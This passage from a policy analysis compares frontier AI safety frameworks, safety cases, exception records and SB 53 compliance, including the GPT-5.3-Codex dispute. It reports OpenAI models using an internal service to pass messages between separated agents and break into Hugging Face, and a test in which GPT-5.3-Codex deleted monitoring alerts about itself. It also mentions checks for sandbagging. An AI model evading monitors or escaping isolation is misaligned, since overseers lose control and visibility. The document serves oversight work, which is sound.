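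The second row shows the main weakness of an acknowledgement deadline. The response took only three minutes, so this alert would have counted as handled under the rule. If it was a highest-priority alert, the August rule already required staff to pause the run about two hours before they did.

If staff spent most of the two and a half hours deciding whether to stop, Control Room, which acts within 35 seconds of a decision, would have saved very little time. The time taken to decide therefore deserves at least as much attention as the speed of the tool. Even if everyone meets OpenAI's August targets, an hour can pass between monitors detecting something worrying and staff clearing the alert, because the targets allow 30 minutes to issue the alert and another 30 to clear it.

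Afterwards, OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers, according to 日本時事新聞, and abandoned training that model. These are serious responses, but the automatic stop had existed on paper before the incident, so OpenAI should also test it regularly, for instance by planting a harmless violation and checking that the run ends. A few successful drills would be weak evidence that the stop is reliable. If each drill is independent, OpenAI would need 59 successes in a row to be 95 percent confident that the stop fails less than 5 percent of the time, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

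Stan also reports that some experts doubt a kill switch would be enough for large AI models in general. These models run across many data centres designed to keep working when one part fails, and the developer may not control all of them. This is a bigger problem for services for customers than for research on a company's own systems.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case would have included the automatic stop that failed as a claim, something like "a run that reaches the internet stops automatically". The evidence might have been a description of the software, but there was no good argument that the software would work in this environment.

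Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan, specialists in safety assurance at the University of York, criticise frontier AI safety cases for leaving out the reasoning that links evidence to claims. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they discuss a published example that goes straight from evidence to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence is enough. If the developer spelled out the reasoning, a reviewer could accept the test result and still dispute the conclusion.

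More broadly, Feakins, Habli and Morgan object that AI developers start work on safety cases too late. Much of the research on AI safety cases concerns the decision to deploy a finished model, so a developer argues that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. They compare this with aircraft engines. Engineers test engines, for example against bird strikes, but rely mainly on careful decisions throughout the design. Critics call it "paper safety" when people write a safety case only at the end, to justify a decision they have already made.

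OpenAI's guidelines address part of this criticism. They require an argument before the run continues, and they cover the training tasks, which the team can still change. But reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Developers may already have decided by then whether to remove dangerous biology from that text. Feakins, Habli and Morgan object to splitting the process into separate safety cases because early decisions affect later risks. OpenAI could meet this objection by requiring each team's argument to include the earlier decisions it depends on.

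*Clear, Compelling Arguments* is also sceptical of an idea that resembles OpenAI's dissenting report. In an influential paper on AI safety cases, Joshua Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers should read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* points out that the British Ministry of Defence and other authorities have considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. This is a fair warning against giving executives two opposing documents and leaving them to pick one. OpenAI's dissenter has the narrower task of finding holes in a particular argument, and the team has to answer each criticism. That seems more useful, although it would still be paper safety if no run ever changed as a result.

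Ryan Greenblatt, who criticised Anthropic's insider amendment, doubts the use of safety cases in general. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan, he thinks safety cases damage the way people reason and developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The three reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Both sides worry that a team will look only for evidence that supports the conclusion it wants. A dissenting report addresses this worry only if its author can request new tests as well as comment on the old ones.

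The Hugging Face incident in July shows the kind of problem a dissenter should look for. 日本時事新聞 describes an internal service that OpenAI's research systems used to fetch software components. The models used it to pass messages between agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart, and to reach the internet. A safety case might have listed the separation of the agents and the isolation from the internet as two protections, each with its own evidence, even though a single service could defeat both.

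### Keeping the argument up to date

A sound safety argument can also become wrong later, for example when attackers invent a new jailbreak or the company adds a product. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that research was still needed on when and how to update a safety case after deployment.

Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed an answer the same year in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*. They borrowed from work on self-driving cars, where engineers link the claims in a safety case to safety indicators that they keep measuring. If an indicator leaves its permitted range, software identifies the claims that depend on it, and people decide whether to repair the argument or restrict the system. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the idea on a safety case template for cyberattack capabilities. They also stressed that the initial argument still has to be right, especially for severe risks,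 because updating it helps little if a single failure would be catastrophic.

The approach needs something meaningful to measure. For misuse, another paper by Clymer and colleagues, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), suggests measuring the effort an attacker needs. In its hypothetical example, a developer asks testers to break the safeguards, estimates how hard it was, and uses that estimate to model how many real attackers would be discouraged. The developer can repeat the measurement after launch to keep its risk estimate up to date.

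Attacker effort is a better measure than the number of blocked requests, which may rise either because the classifier has improved or because more people are attacking it. But the developer still has to guess how real attackers would respond to an obstacle, and a new attack method can make the latest estimate obsolete within a day. Measuring effort also lets a developer compare two different safeguards, which it needs to do for an exception. The Frontier Model Forum treats detecting harmful requests and controlling access as separate kinds of protection. They are difficult to compare directly, but a developer can at least ask whether both require the same effort from an attacker.

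### A sample exception record

In a hypothetical example, a developer offers a model that could help people make biological weapons. The model's safety case relies on a classifier that blocks dangerous requests and answers on every product. The developer is about to launch a voice assistant, but the classifier for spoken conversations is late.

One claim in the safety case is that no more than 1 percent of harmful requests get a harmful answer on any product. The model refuses 90 percent of these requests and the classifier stops 95 percent of the rest, so 0.5 percent succeed (0.10 × 0.05). Another claim is that nightly monitoring finds persistent attackers before they collect enough answers to build a weapon.

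The team proposes to turn each spoken request and each draft answer into text, run the existing text classifier on both, and play the answer only if both pass. The record reads as follows:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unmet requirement | The voice assistant has no audio classifier, because the training recordings arrived late |
| Claim weakened | No more than 1 percent of harmful requests get a harmful answer on any product |
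| Substitute | Transcription and the text classifier, with every answer held until the check is complete |
| New risk | The transcription may mishear technical terms, so the assistant works only in English and refuses when the transcription is uncertain |
| Evidence of equivalence | 10 of 2,000 harmful spoken requests succeeded; testers needed 31 hours to find a reliable way past the safeguards, compared with 33 on the text products |
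| Challenge | A tester from another team tried accents, background noise and spelled-out words; the product team fixed two problems and repeated the tests |
| Owner | The head of safety, by name, accepts the residual risk; the head of the voice team must deliver the audio classifier |
| Period | 1 June at 09:00 to 1 July at 09:00, or 30 days |
| Early termination | More than 1 percent of requests succeed in a weekly test; a tester finds a universal jailbreak; the nightly monitoring fails; or the transcription or text classifier stops working |
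| Default | The voice assistant shuts down, and the text products continue |

Ten successes in 2,000 attempts is 0.5 percent, the same rate as with the original classifier. The developer can be 95 percent confident that the true rate on requests of this kind is below about 0.85 percent, which is within the limit. A smaller test might not have been enough to show this. With 4 successes in 600 attempts, the measured rate would have been 0.7 percent, but the true rate could easily have been as high as 1.5 percent, so the claim would have been unproven. Real attackers will also try things that were not in the test, which is why the record includes the time testers needed to break the safeguards.

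With the substitute in place, the voice and text products depend on the same classifier, so a jailbreak that defeats it on one may work on the other. The head of safety can reasonably accept this risk for 30 days, but it is one reason the developer must still provide a separate audio classifier.

The expiry should work as Control Room does. The voice assistant has permission to use the model until 09:00 on 1 July. After that, the software that runs the model refuses its requests, without anyone having to decide to switch the product off. If the team needs more time, it has to repeat the tests and persuade someone more senior than the head of safety before the deadline. The early triggers are the indicators of a dynamic safety case, each connected to the claim that would otherwise fail.

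### How a weak substitute breaks the argument

The team could instead have proposed launching the voice assistant without a classifier and reviewing the recordings more closely every night. That plan would be cheaper, wouldn't delay users and would sound responsible. The record would still have an owner, an expiry date and a substitute.

But 10 percent of harmful requests would now succeed, because the model's refusals would be the only remaining safeguard. That is 20 times the original rate and 10 times the limit, so the first claim fails immediately.

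The second claim also fails, although nobody has changed the monitoring. Suppose an attacker needs 20 useful answers and sends 200 requests a day. With the classifier, about one request a day succeeds, so the attack takes around 20 days. If each nightly review has a 30 percent chance of spotting the account, the chance that it misses the attacker on all 19 nights before the last day is 0.7¹⁹, or about 0.1 percent. Without the classifier, about 20 of the first day's 200 requests succeed, so the attacker has all 20 answers before the first review.

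Better monitoring would not solve this, because even a review that caught every attacker on the first night would be too late. The classifier had blocked most answers and given the monitors time to work, and the team had replaced neither function. The team had also counted the monitoring twice, as the second safeguard and as the substitute for the first, which the payment card rules prohibit.

The team could make its proposal acceptable by holding each answer until a reviewer approved it, but this would make the voice assistant too slow to be useful. It could instead offer the product only to a few vetted customers. That might work, but the team would need separate evidence that an attacker could not get through the vetting or steal an approved account. Without that evidence, the head of safety should refuse the exception, and the voice assistant should stay unavailable until the audio classifier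 is ready.

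## Who accepts the remaining risk at Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

An exception process works only if someone has the authority to refuse. Anthropic gives that authority to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI gives it to the chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group. In their frameworks, Meta identifies two officers by title, Microsoft refers to a group of executives, Google refers to an "appropriate governance function", and xAI does not specify who decides.

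### Google's critical levels and early warnings

Google DeepMind builds its framework around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). To define one, it identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum abilities the model would need. For example, a model reaches the weapons level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google puts no number on "severe". The framework has similar levels for cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Version 3.1 (April 2026) added Tracked Capability Levels for some risks that are significant but not severe.

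Google normally tests a new frontier model before its first external release. It calls the tests early warning evaluations because they measure how close a model is to a critical level, as well as whether it has reached one. If the model crosses an alert threshold, Google analyses the risk and prepares a response plan, which usually means applying safeguards. But if Google concludes that the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may be to move the alert threshold. That can be reasonable, since a threshold that triggers too early is not much use. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed a similar correction, but required the company to amend the policy before it continued training. Google's framework does not specify who may approve moving the threshold.

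Once a model reaches a critical level, Google develops safeguards, tests them, and writes a residual risk assessment with a safety case. The governance function has to accept both before an external release. The framework's three-sentence section on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and describes responsibilities as "clearly defined", but identifies no officer, committee or team. Google may well have a clear internal process, but an outsider cannot tell whether the people who accept the risk are also responsible for launching the product.

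For the misuse levels, the approval also covers only external releases, because Google doesn't require adequate deployment safeguards for internal use or further development. A model at the critical cyber level could therefore run inside the company without this approval, although Google would still have to protect its weights. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so this is a serious gap for models that can hack. Google partly closes it with its levels for AI research and misalignment, which require approval before "high-risk" internal uses, such as building security infrastructure.

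Google recommends a security level for each critical capability level, but it may accept less security for a model if it judges the existing protection adequate, for instance because that protection matches what other developers give similar models. This makes formal exceptions largely unnecessary. The ordinary rule already allows this marginal-risk argument, so nobody has to invoke it publicly.

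### Two Gemini models under the framework

Gemini 3.1 Pro is an example of the early warning working. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an entry in an archive of company documents, the model reached Google's alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level, and Google kept its mitigations in place. Under a framework with only the critical threshold, the same result would have counted as a pass.

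Google was more cautious with its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon. On 30 September 2026 it withheld the model from the public for the time being and gave only limited access, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Two weeks later, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described Google's approach to the model's safety and security.

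Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) follows the order of the framework. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, it starts with threat modelling, then assesses the model against the critical level and the new tracked level. Further fixed tests and independent outside testing come next. Before the conclusion, the report considers whether the model recognised that it was being tested or underperformed on purpose. This check is essential because a model that reaches neither kind of level automatically counts as an acceptable risk under the framework, so a model that hid its abilities would avoid the safety case.

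The report also covers trusted access, including the Fairwind Program. Limiting access can replace other safeguards, and the scope of a release is one factor in risk assessment under Google's framework. But the framework does not require Google to disclose who accepted the risk of a limited release, or who later agreed to widen access.

### Meta's three stages

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, also of April 2026, divides the work into anticipating, evaluating and mitigating, and deciding.

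To anticipate risks, Meta estimates what a planned model will be able to do and how the company will release it. It then tests a "reference class" of comparable models, its own and other companies', to learn what to expect. It also holds workshops with experts to look for new ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe.

In the next stage, Meta usually tests the model without safeguards to find the upper limit of the risk. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk then rate the model's risk as moderate or lower, high, or critical. A model is high-risk if releasing it could substantially contribute to one of the catastrophe scenarios Meta has defined. The rating determines which protections the model needs.

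Finally, staff assess the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. The Chief AI Officer or the Director can order more tests, demand better safeguards or approve the release. Another passage requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment. The two passages are compatible if the Director can delay a release but only the Chief AI Officer can authorise one. Meta should make this explicit.

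Even so, this is a clear improvement on Meta's earlier framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, criticised that framework for leaving decision-making authority unclear. The remaining weakness is a lack of independence, because the Director works under the Chief AI Officer and the two of them rate the danger and then judge whether the safeguards have reduced it. Meta's board generally oversees compliance, but the framework does not give it a vote on a release.

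Meta also has the clearest rule about unfinished assessments. In its cybersecurity tests, a model first tries simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. If it solves at least 75 percent of the challenges in any category, Meta provisionally rates it as high-risk and does not deploy it in the planned form until it has completed harder tests. This precautionary classification is fail-closed because a delay in testing delays the release. The threshold is fairly easy to reach. If all challenges were equally hard and attempts were independent, a model that succeeded on only 13 percent of attempts would reach it, because 1 − 0.87¹⁰ is about 75 percent.

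Some of the other limits are too lenient. In Meta's example of a biology test, a model with safeguards must refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time, and at least 40 percent of the time under attack. A model could meet the first limit while giving harmful answers to up to one in five requests made without an attack. Meta calls the figures illustrative, may raise them for more dangerous models, and also wants strong evidence that the safeguards resist attacks. But 80 percent is a weak minimum when the safeguards are supposed to reduce a model's risk from high to moderate.

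Meta's change log shows that it broadened its high-risk and critical categories but loosened the restrictions attached to them. A model previously had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophe scenario, in general, to fall into either category. Now it usually only has to contribute substantially, so more models should qualify. Meta also replaced "Stop" at the critical level with "Develop with Mitigations", and "Do not release" at the high level with "Deploy with mitigations". The new rules still block a model until Meta has validated its safeguards, but they give the officers more to decide because the default is now to proceed under conditions.

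Meta promises to protect the weights of a critical-risk model as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". Oddly, it does not attach this condition to high-risk models, which are less dangerous.

### How the form of release changes Meta's requirements

Meta distinguishes five forms of release: to its own staff, to vetted outsiders, to a small percentage of product users, to product users generally, and to everyone as downloadable weights. The form determines how hard Meta tries to bring out a model's abilities in testing. For internal use, it runs its cybersecurity tests on the base model. For its apps and API, it adds tools that could make the model more effective. If it plans to publish the weights or let customers fine-tune the model, it also trains the model further on dangerous tasks, since an attacker could do the same.

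The safeguards also have to withstand different attackers depending on how the model is released. A customer using the API can try jailbreaks, while someone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. The same model may therefore be acceptable as a service but too dangerous to release with its weights. If Meta later wants to publish the weights of a model it already offers as a service, it has to update its preparedness report, the public account of its tests and safeguards.

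Meta cannot reverse a decision to publish weights, so whoever approves an open release accepts the residual risk permanently. That decision needs the strictest approval, but Meta's framework assigns the same approvers to open releases as to other releases.

Meta applies a lighter rule to trials with a small share of users. It does a preliminary assessment if the model is likely to be more capable than earlier ones, and it must address any materially higher risk before the trial. But it publishes the findings only with the later general release, so members of the public may use a model before anyone outside the company can read them.

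### xAI's unnamed risk owners

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, now operates as SpaceXAI, the name that Axios' *Scoop* (2026) used when the company launched Grok 4.5 in July. Its current framework, which xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June, contains a broad fail-closed rule. The company "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. Unlike Google's rule for misuse, this one covers development as well.

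However, xAI does not specify who makes that decision. Its framework mentions "risk owners" only in the section on incident reporting and does not identify them by name or title. They are responsible for reducing risks and watching for incidents. The framework does not give them the power to accept residual risk or block a release, so they are not risk owners in the usual sense.

xAI's new framework also drops the numeric test limits that the company had six months earlier, in its December 2025 framework. Under those limits, xAI (2025) would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The model also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares what a model says under pressure to lie with what it says when asked neutrally. The company had planned to add more limits.

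Losing the honesty limit matters little, because a model that lied 49 percent of the time would have passed. The limit for biology and chemistry was more useful, because outsiders could have compared it with a published result. SpaceXAI still measures honesty, and its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* includes a version of the MASK test, but the framework no longer sets a score that would prevent a release.

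xAI had dropped numbers before. Stelling and colleagues found that its draft framework had contained specific capability thresholds, which were missing from the final version of August 2025. Grok 4, which the company had released in July, exceeded the draft's cybersecurity thresholds. This does not prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4, but a published reason for the change would have helped to rule that out.

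The June revision removed one broad exception from xAI's framework. Under the December version, xAI could conceivably release a model because the expected benefits outweighed a risk identified by a particular benchmark. Under the June version, the final decision still rests on "an overall judgment".

In an emergency, xAI says it may revoke the accounts involved. It may also shut a system down completely until it has a more targeted response, if keeping the system running would "materially and unjustifiably" increase the likelihood of a risk. Since xAI says only that it "may" do this, the system keeps running unless somebody decides to stop it. The framework doesn't specify who decides or how quickly they must act, which makes it much harder to check than OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts.

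### Executive approval at Microsoft

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) starts with general tests of abilities such as reasoning and software engineering. Microsoft runs them at several points during training, before deployment, and at least every six months. If a model performs at the frontier, Microsoft assesses it more deeply and rates it low, medium, high or critical for each dangerous capability. If a rating is high or critical, Microsoft has to add safeguards and test the model again.

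The Executive Officers responsible for the company's AI governance programme, "or their delegates", receive the results and a recommendation. The recommendation must establish that the safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the model can be deployed securely. All three conditions must hold, so large benefits cannot make up for a high risk. The officers must also satisfy themselves that the staff who wrote the recommendation made a good-faith effort to discover what the model can do. This duty is useful because a risk owner who merely signs a summary may never learn that little effort went into the tests.

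Microsoft does not give the officers' titles or limit who may act as a delegate, so the decision could pass to someone much more junior, who might also be responsible for meeting a launch date. The NIST framework for US government systems requires the authorising official to make the decision personally. Internal audit and the board provide some oversight at Microsoft, but neither has to approve a release.

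Of the four companies, Microsoft makes the firmest promise to stop. If it identifies a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it "will pause development and deployment" until it can. The promise is weakest for loss of control and harmful manipulation, because Microsoft is still researching how to test for these risks and how much risk to accept.

In September 2026, THE Journal reported that Microsoft had drafted a separate code of conduct for its models. The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. It describes how a model should behave and does not replace the process for approving a model's release. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and the February framework predates it.

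### The four frameworks compared

| Question | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges that a model has reached a threshold? | Not specified | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | Not specified | Not specified |
| Who decides that the safeguards suffice? | "Appropriate governance function" | Chief AI Officer or Director | Not specified | Executive Officers or their delegates |
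| Who owns the residual risk? | Not specified; the governance function accepts it | In effect, the Chief AI Officer | Unidentified "risk owners", with no stated power to accept it | In effect, the Executive Officers |
| Who can stop a release? | The governance function, by withholding approval | Either officer | Not specified | The Executive Officers or their delegates |
| What happens before launch if nobody decides? | No external release; most internal work continues | No release of a high-risk or critical model | No development, release or use | No release |
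| Type of decision-maker | Unnamed body | Officers named by title | Unnamed leadership | Group of executives without titles |

None of the four companies names a committee to make the decision. Google's governance function may be a committee, but the framework does not specify this. A product team could find a committee harder to pressure than a single executive, though committee members can also shift responsibility to one another. Meta's decision-makers are the easiest to hold to account, because anyone can find out who held the two posts when the company released a model.

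The row on missing decisions covers the period before launch, when all four companies require somebody to approve a dangerous model. After launch, that approval lasts until somebody revokes it. Microsoft repeats its general tests every six months and xAI repeats its full risk assessment every year, but neither company commits to withdrawing a model if the review is late. Google and Meta do not set an end date for approvals either.

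### How the December 2025 study graded them

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the twelve published frameworks on four equally weighted subjects: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. A framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on each of 65 criteria. One researcher gave most of the initial scores, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. The team published a quotation and its reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can challenge individual scores.

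| Subject | Microsoft | xAI | Meta | Google DeepMind | Median of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 25% | 16% | 15% | 12% | 20% |
| Treating risks | 28% | 5% | 20% | 27% | 21% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 13% | 21% | 27% | 21% | 17% |
| Identifying risks | 7% | 22% | 23% | 22% | 16% |
| Overall | 18% | 16% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

The governance row is the most relevant to who accepts the risk, and the companies rank differently on it than they do overall. Microsoft scored highest of the four, and Google scored lowest, with less than half of Microsoft's score. Anthropic scored 49 percent. A company that copied the best governance rule already in use for each criterion would have scored 75 percent, far higher than the equivalent figure for any of the other three subjects. Companies could therefore improve their governance largely by adopting rules that other developers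 have already written.

The study also looked for an executive whose job is to manage risk. Anthropic scored 75 percent, and Microsoft scored 25 percent for mentioning a related role without much detail. The median score was zero. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for involving internal auditors.

The overall scores are less informative. Governance counts for only a quarter of the total, so Meta could double its governance score to 30 percent and gain less than four points overall. The scoring also involves so much judgement that a one-point difference between Meta and Google means little. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third, a possible conflict of interest that the researchers disclosed.

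All four companies have published new versions of their frameworks since the study. Google was on version 3.0 when METR compared the frameworks, and Meta still had its original one. Meta would probably score better on governance because it now names its decision-makers and promises to protect staff who report breaches. xAI would probably lose points for removing its numeric limits, though it now describes its assessment process in more detail. Google's new description of its governance is too general to help much. Anthropic has also rewritten its policy, but OpenAI still uses the framework the study graded.

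### Whether the published text matters

Critics of such comparisons often object that written policies reveal little about what companies do. Stelling and colleagues concede that a careful company with a sparse document may score too low, and that another may score well and then break its promises.

In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had released Grok 4 without publishing any safety testing, although the company had committed at the Seoul summit to be transparent about its risk assessments. Fortune (2025) also reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring without the promised model card, which raised concerns that it was putting speed before transparency.

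Rankings also differ when assessments include practice. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google, but they note that AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do, gave Google 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth and xAI down from fourth to seventh, giving xAI a failing grade. These moves fit how the two companies' frameworks have changed, but the index covers much more than frameworks, so it is weak evidence that the new wording changed anything.

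The objection is therefore right about safety, since these documents don't establish that Meta's models are safer than Google's. It is much less convincing about accountability, because the written rule determines what counts as a breach. When Anthropic discovered that its classifiers had been off for contractors, it could compare what had happened with a clear requirement. Releasing a model that answered one in ten dangerous questions would have broken xAI's December 2025 framework, but might not break its current one.

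Vague wording also makes it harder to study what companies do in practice. A journalist can ask whether Meta's Chief AI Officer approved a particular release, and the company has to confirm it, deny it or refuse to answer. When a framework names only an "appropriate governance function", it is unclear whose approval to ask about. All four companies could fix this by adding a line to each model's safety report with the title of the person who accepted the residual risk, the date they accepted it, and the next review date.

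## Departures from a published framework under California, New York and EU rules

Until recently, a developer that broke its own safety framework risked little beyond harm to its reputation. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, and the European Union's Code of Practice sets some minimum contents for a framework. Under all three, developers still write most of the rules they must follow.

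### What SB 53 requires

The strictest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), such a company must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does.

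The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, mitigations, security for unreleased weights, and the review of mitigations before a release or extensive internal use. But the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject. The law sets no minimum level of protection and does not require the company to promise to pause.

California requires a company to review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The company could therefore change a rule, release a model under the new rule the next day and explain the change four weeks later. Anthropic's insider amendment came only eight days before the launch of Opus 4, but that is more notice than California requires. A company does have to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a model, with a summary of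 its risk assessments and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework, so a careful reader might notice a missing step.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. Large developers may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption does not cover the duty to follow the framework, so a company that honestly misreads its own rules can still be in breach.

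Penalties under SB 53 depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. The law does not specify how to count violations, so three releases that break the same rule could count as one violation or three. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the law does not give the state the power to block a release. A company might decide that paying the fine would cost less than delaying a release for months.

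### Whether a developer may write its own exceptions

SB 53 does not prohibit a company from including an exception procedure in its framework. Suppose the framework lets the head of safety approve a substitute safeguard for 30 days. A launch under that clause complies with the framework if the company follows the procedure. Without the clause, the same launch would probably be a breach, even if the substitute worked well.

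If a framework's exceptions were so broad that it no longer described how the company reduces risk, the Attorney General could argue that the framework did not comply with the law. A company that advertised a strict rule and concealed how often it granted exceptions could also be making a misleading statement.

The six ways of departing from a requirement would probably fare as follows, although courts may read the law differently:

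| Departure | Probable position under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Written exception | Lawful if the framework provides for it and the company follows the procedure |
| Interim substitute | Lawful if the framework allows substitutes and this one meets the published standard |
| Exemption for vetted users | Lawful if the framework provides for it |
| Marginal-risk adjustment | Lawful if the company meets the conditions it has set itself, such as a public acknowledgement |
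| Amendment | Lawful, but the company must publish a material change and its reasons within 30 days |
| Narrow reading | Lawful only if the reading is correct |

The duty to comply makes vague wording the easiest protection against liability. A company that promises a classifier on every product can be fined if one is missing, but a promise of mitigations "as appropriate" is hard to breach. An explicit exception clause also protects the company and gives outsiders a rule they can check, so California should prefer such clauses to vague promises.

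The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal government body. This exception has no end date.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A disagreement about a narrow reading arose about a month after SB 53 took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, the safety report for its new coding model. This was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out, so it applied the classification as a precaution. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's main tests and succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks.

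The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by failing to apply a safeguard required at that level. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

The argument concerns one row of a table in the Preparedness Framework, where OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" of a model that is High in cybersecurity. These safeguards are meant to stop a model that deceives its developer or sabotages its work. The requirement concerns use by OpenAI's own staff, so a public release does not trigger it. But OpenAI was already using GPT-5.3-Codex internally, and in the system card it did not argue that this use was too small to count as large-scale.

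OpenAI argued instead that the safeguards are needed only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions, sufficient for a serious attack, without human direction. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability. It conceded that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it.

### Testing the two readings

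The words "in conjunction with" appear in the disputed row, in the column that describes the risk. According to that column, a model able to get around sandboxes and monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control over every other risk if it also had long-range autonomy. The column listing the required safeguards does not mention autonomy. OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a safeguard may be unnecessary if the risk it addresses cannot arise.

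Other parts of the framework support the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims it may make in a safeguards report to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. If the requirement applied only to models with long-range autonomy, that claim would be almost useless for a High model, because any model that needed the report would already be autonomous.

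A separate table, on long-range autonomy, lists a misalignment safeguards report as the response for a model that is High or Critical in any tracked category. Read literally, this applies to GPT-5.3-Codex whether or not it has long-range autonomy. However, the column is headed "Potential response", and OpenAI may have meant the report only for models that turn out to have such autonomy.

The 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written before the dispute, read the High level in cybersecurity as "probably" requiring misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found the wording unambiguous. The wording is somewhat ambiguous, but the Midas Project's reading is the better one.

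Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, the company had to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and relied on proxy tests and expert judgement. The model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks run by Irregular. But US government testers found that it kept making progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that its results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

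In one simulated attack, GPT-5.3-Codex found a key in a log, used it to enter the network's monitoring system and deleted the alerts about its own activity. It showed some of the ability to evade monitoring that the disputed row describes. The testers had told it to attack the network, so the test does not show that it would turn against OpenAI.

OpenAI could not rule out that the model was High in cybersecurity, so it treated the model as High, a fail-closed approach to the capability. It also had no reliable way to rule out long-range autonomy, but it assumed the model lacked it, so its approach to the safeguard was fail-open.

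OpenAI had monitored its internal use of Codex for five months, but it reviewed the model's actions only after they had happened. According to the system card, this monitoring did not prevent harm in the way that a safeguards report for internal deployment would require. If the Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI probably breached its framework, unless it had adequate safeguards that it did not describe.

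OpenAI could easily have avoided the legal question before using the model widely, either by amending the row and publishing its reasons, which SB 53 allows, or by writing an exception with an expiry date. Instead, it explained its interpretation in a note in the system card. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The group later listed the case under "Evading the rules" in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

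The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official finding on the dispute is publicly known. The question came up again in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, although the break-in does not settle what the February wording meant. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reports that some experts doubted OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard.

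### A separate framework for legal duties

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet legal requirements. OpenAI designates this document, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under SB 53. It is also the public summary of the framework OpenAI maintains under the EU Code of Practice.

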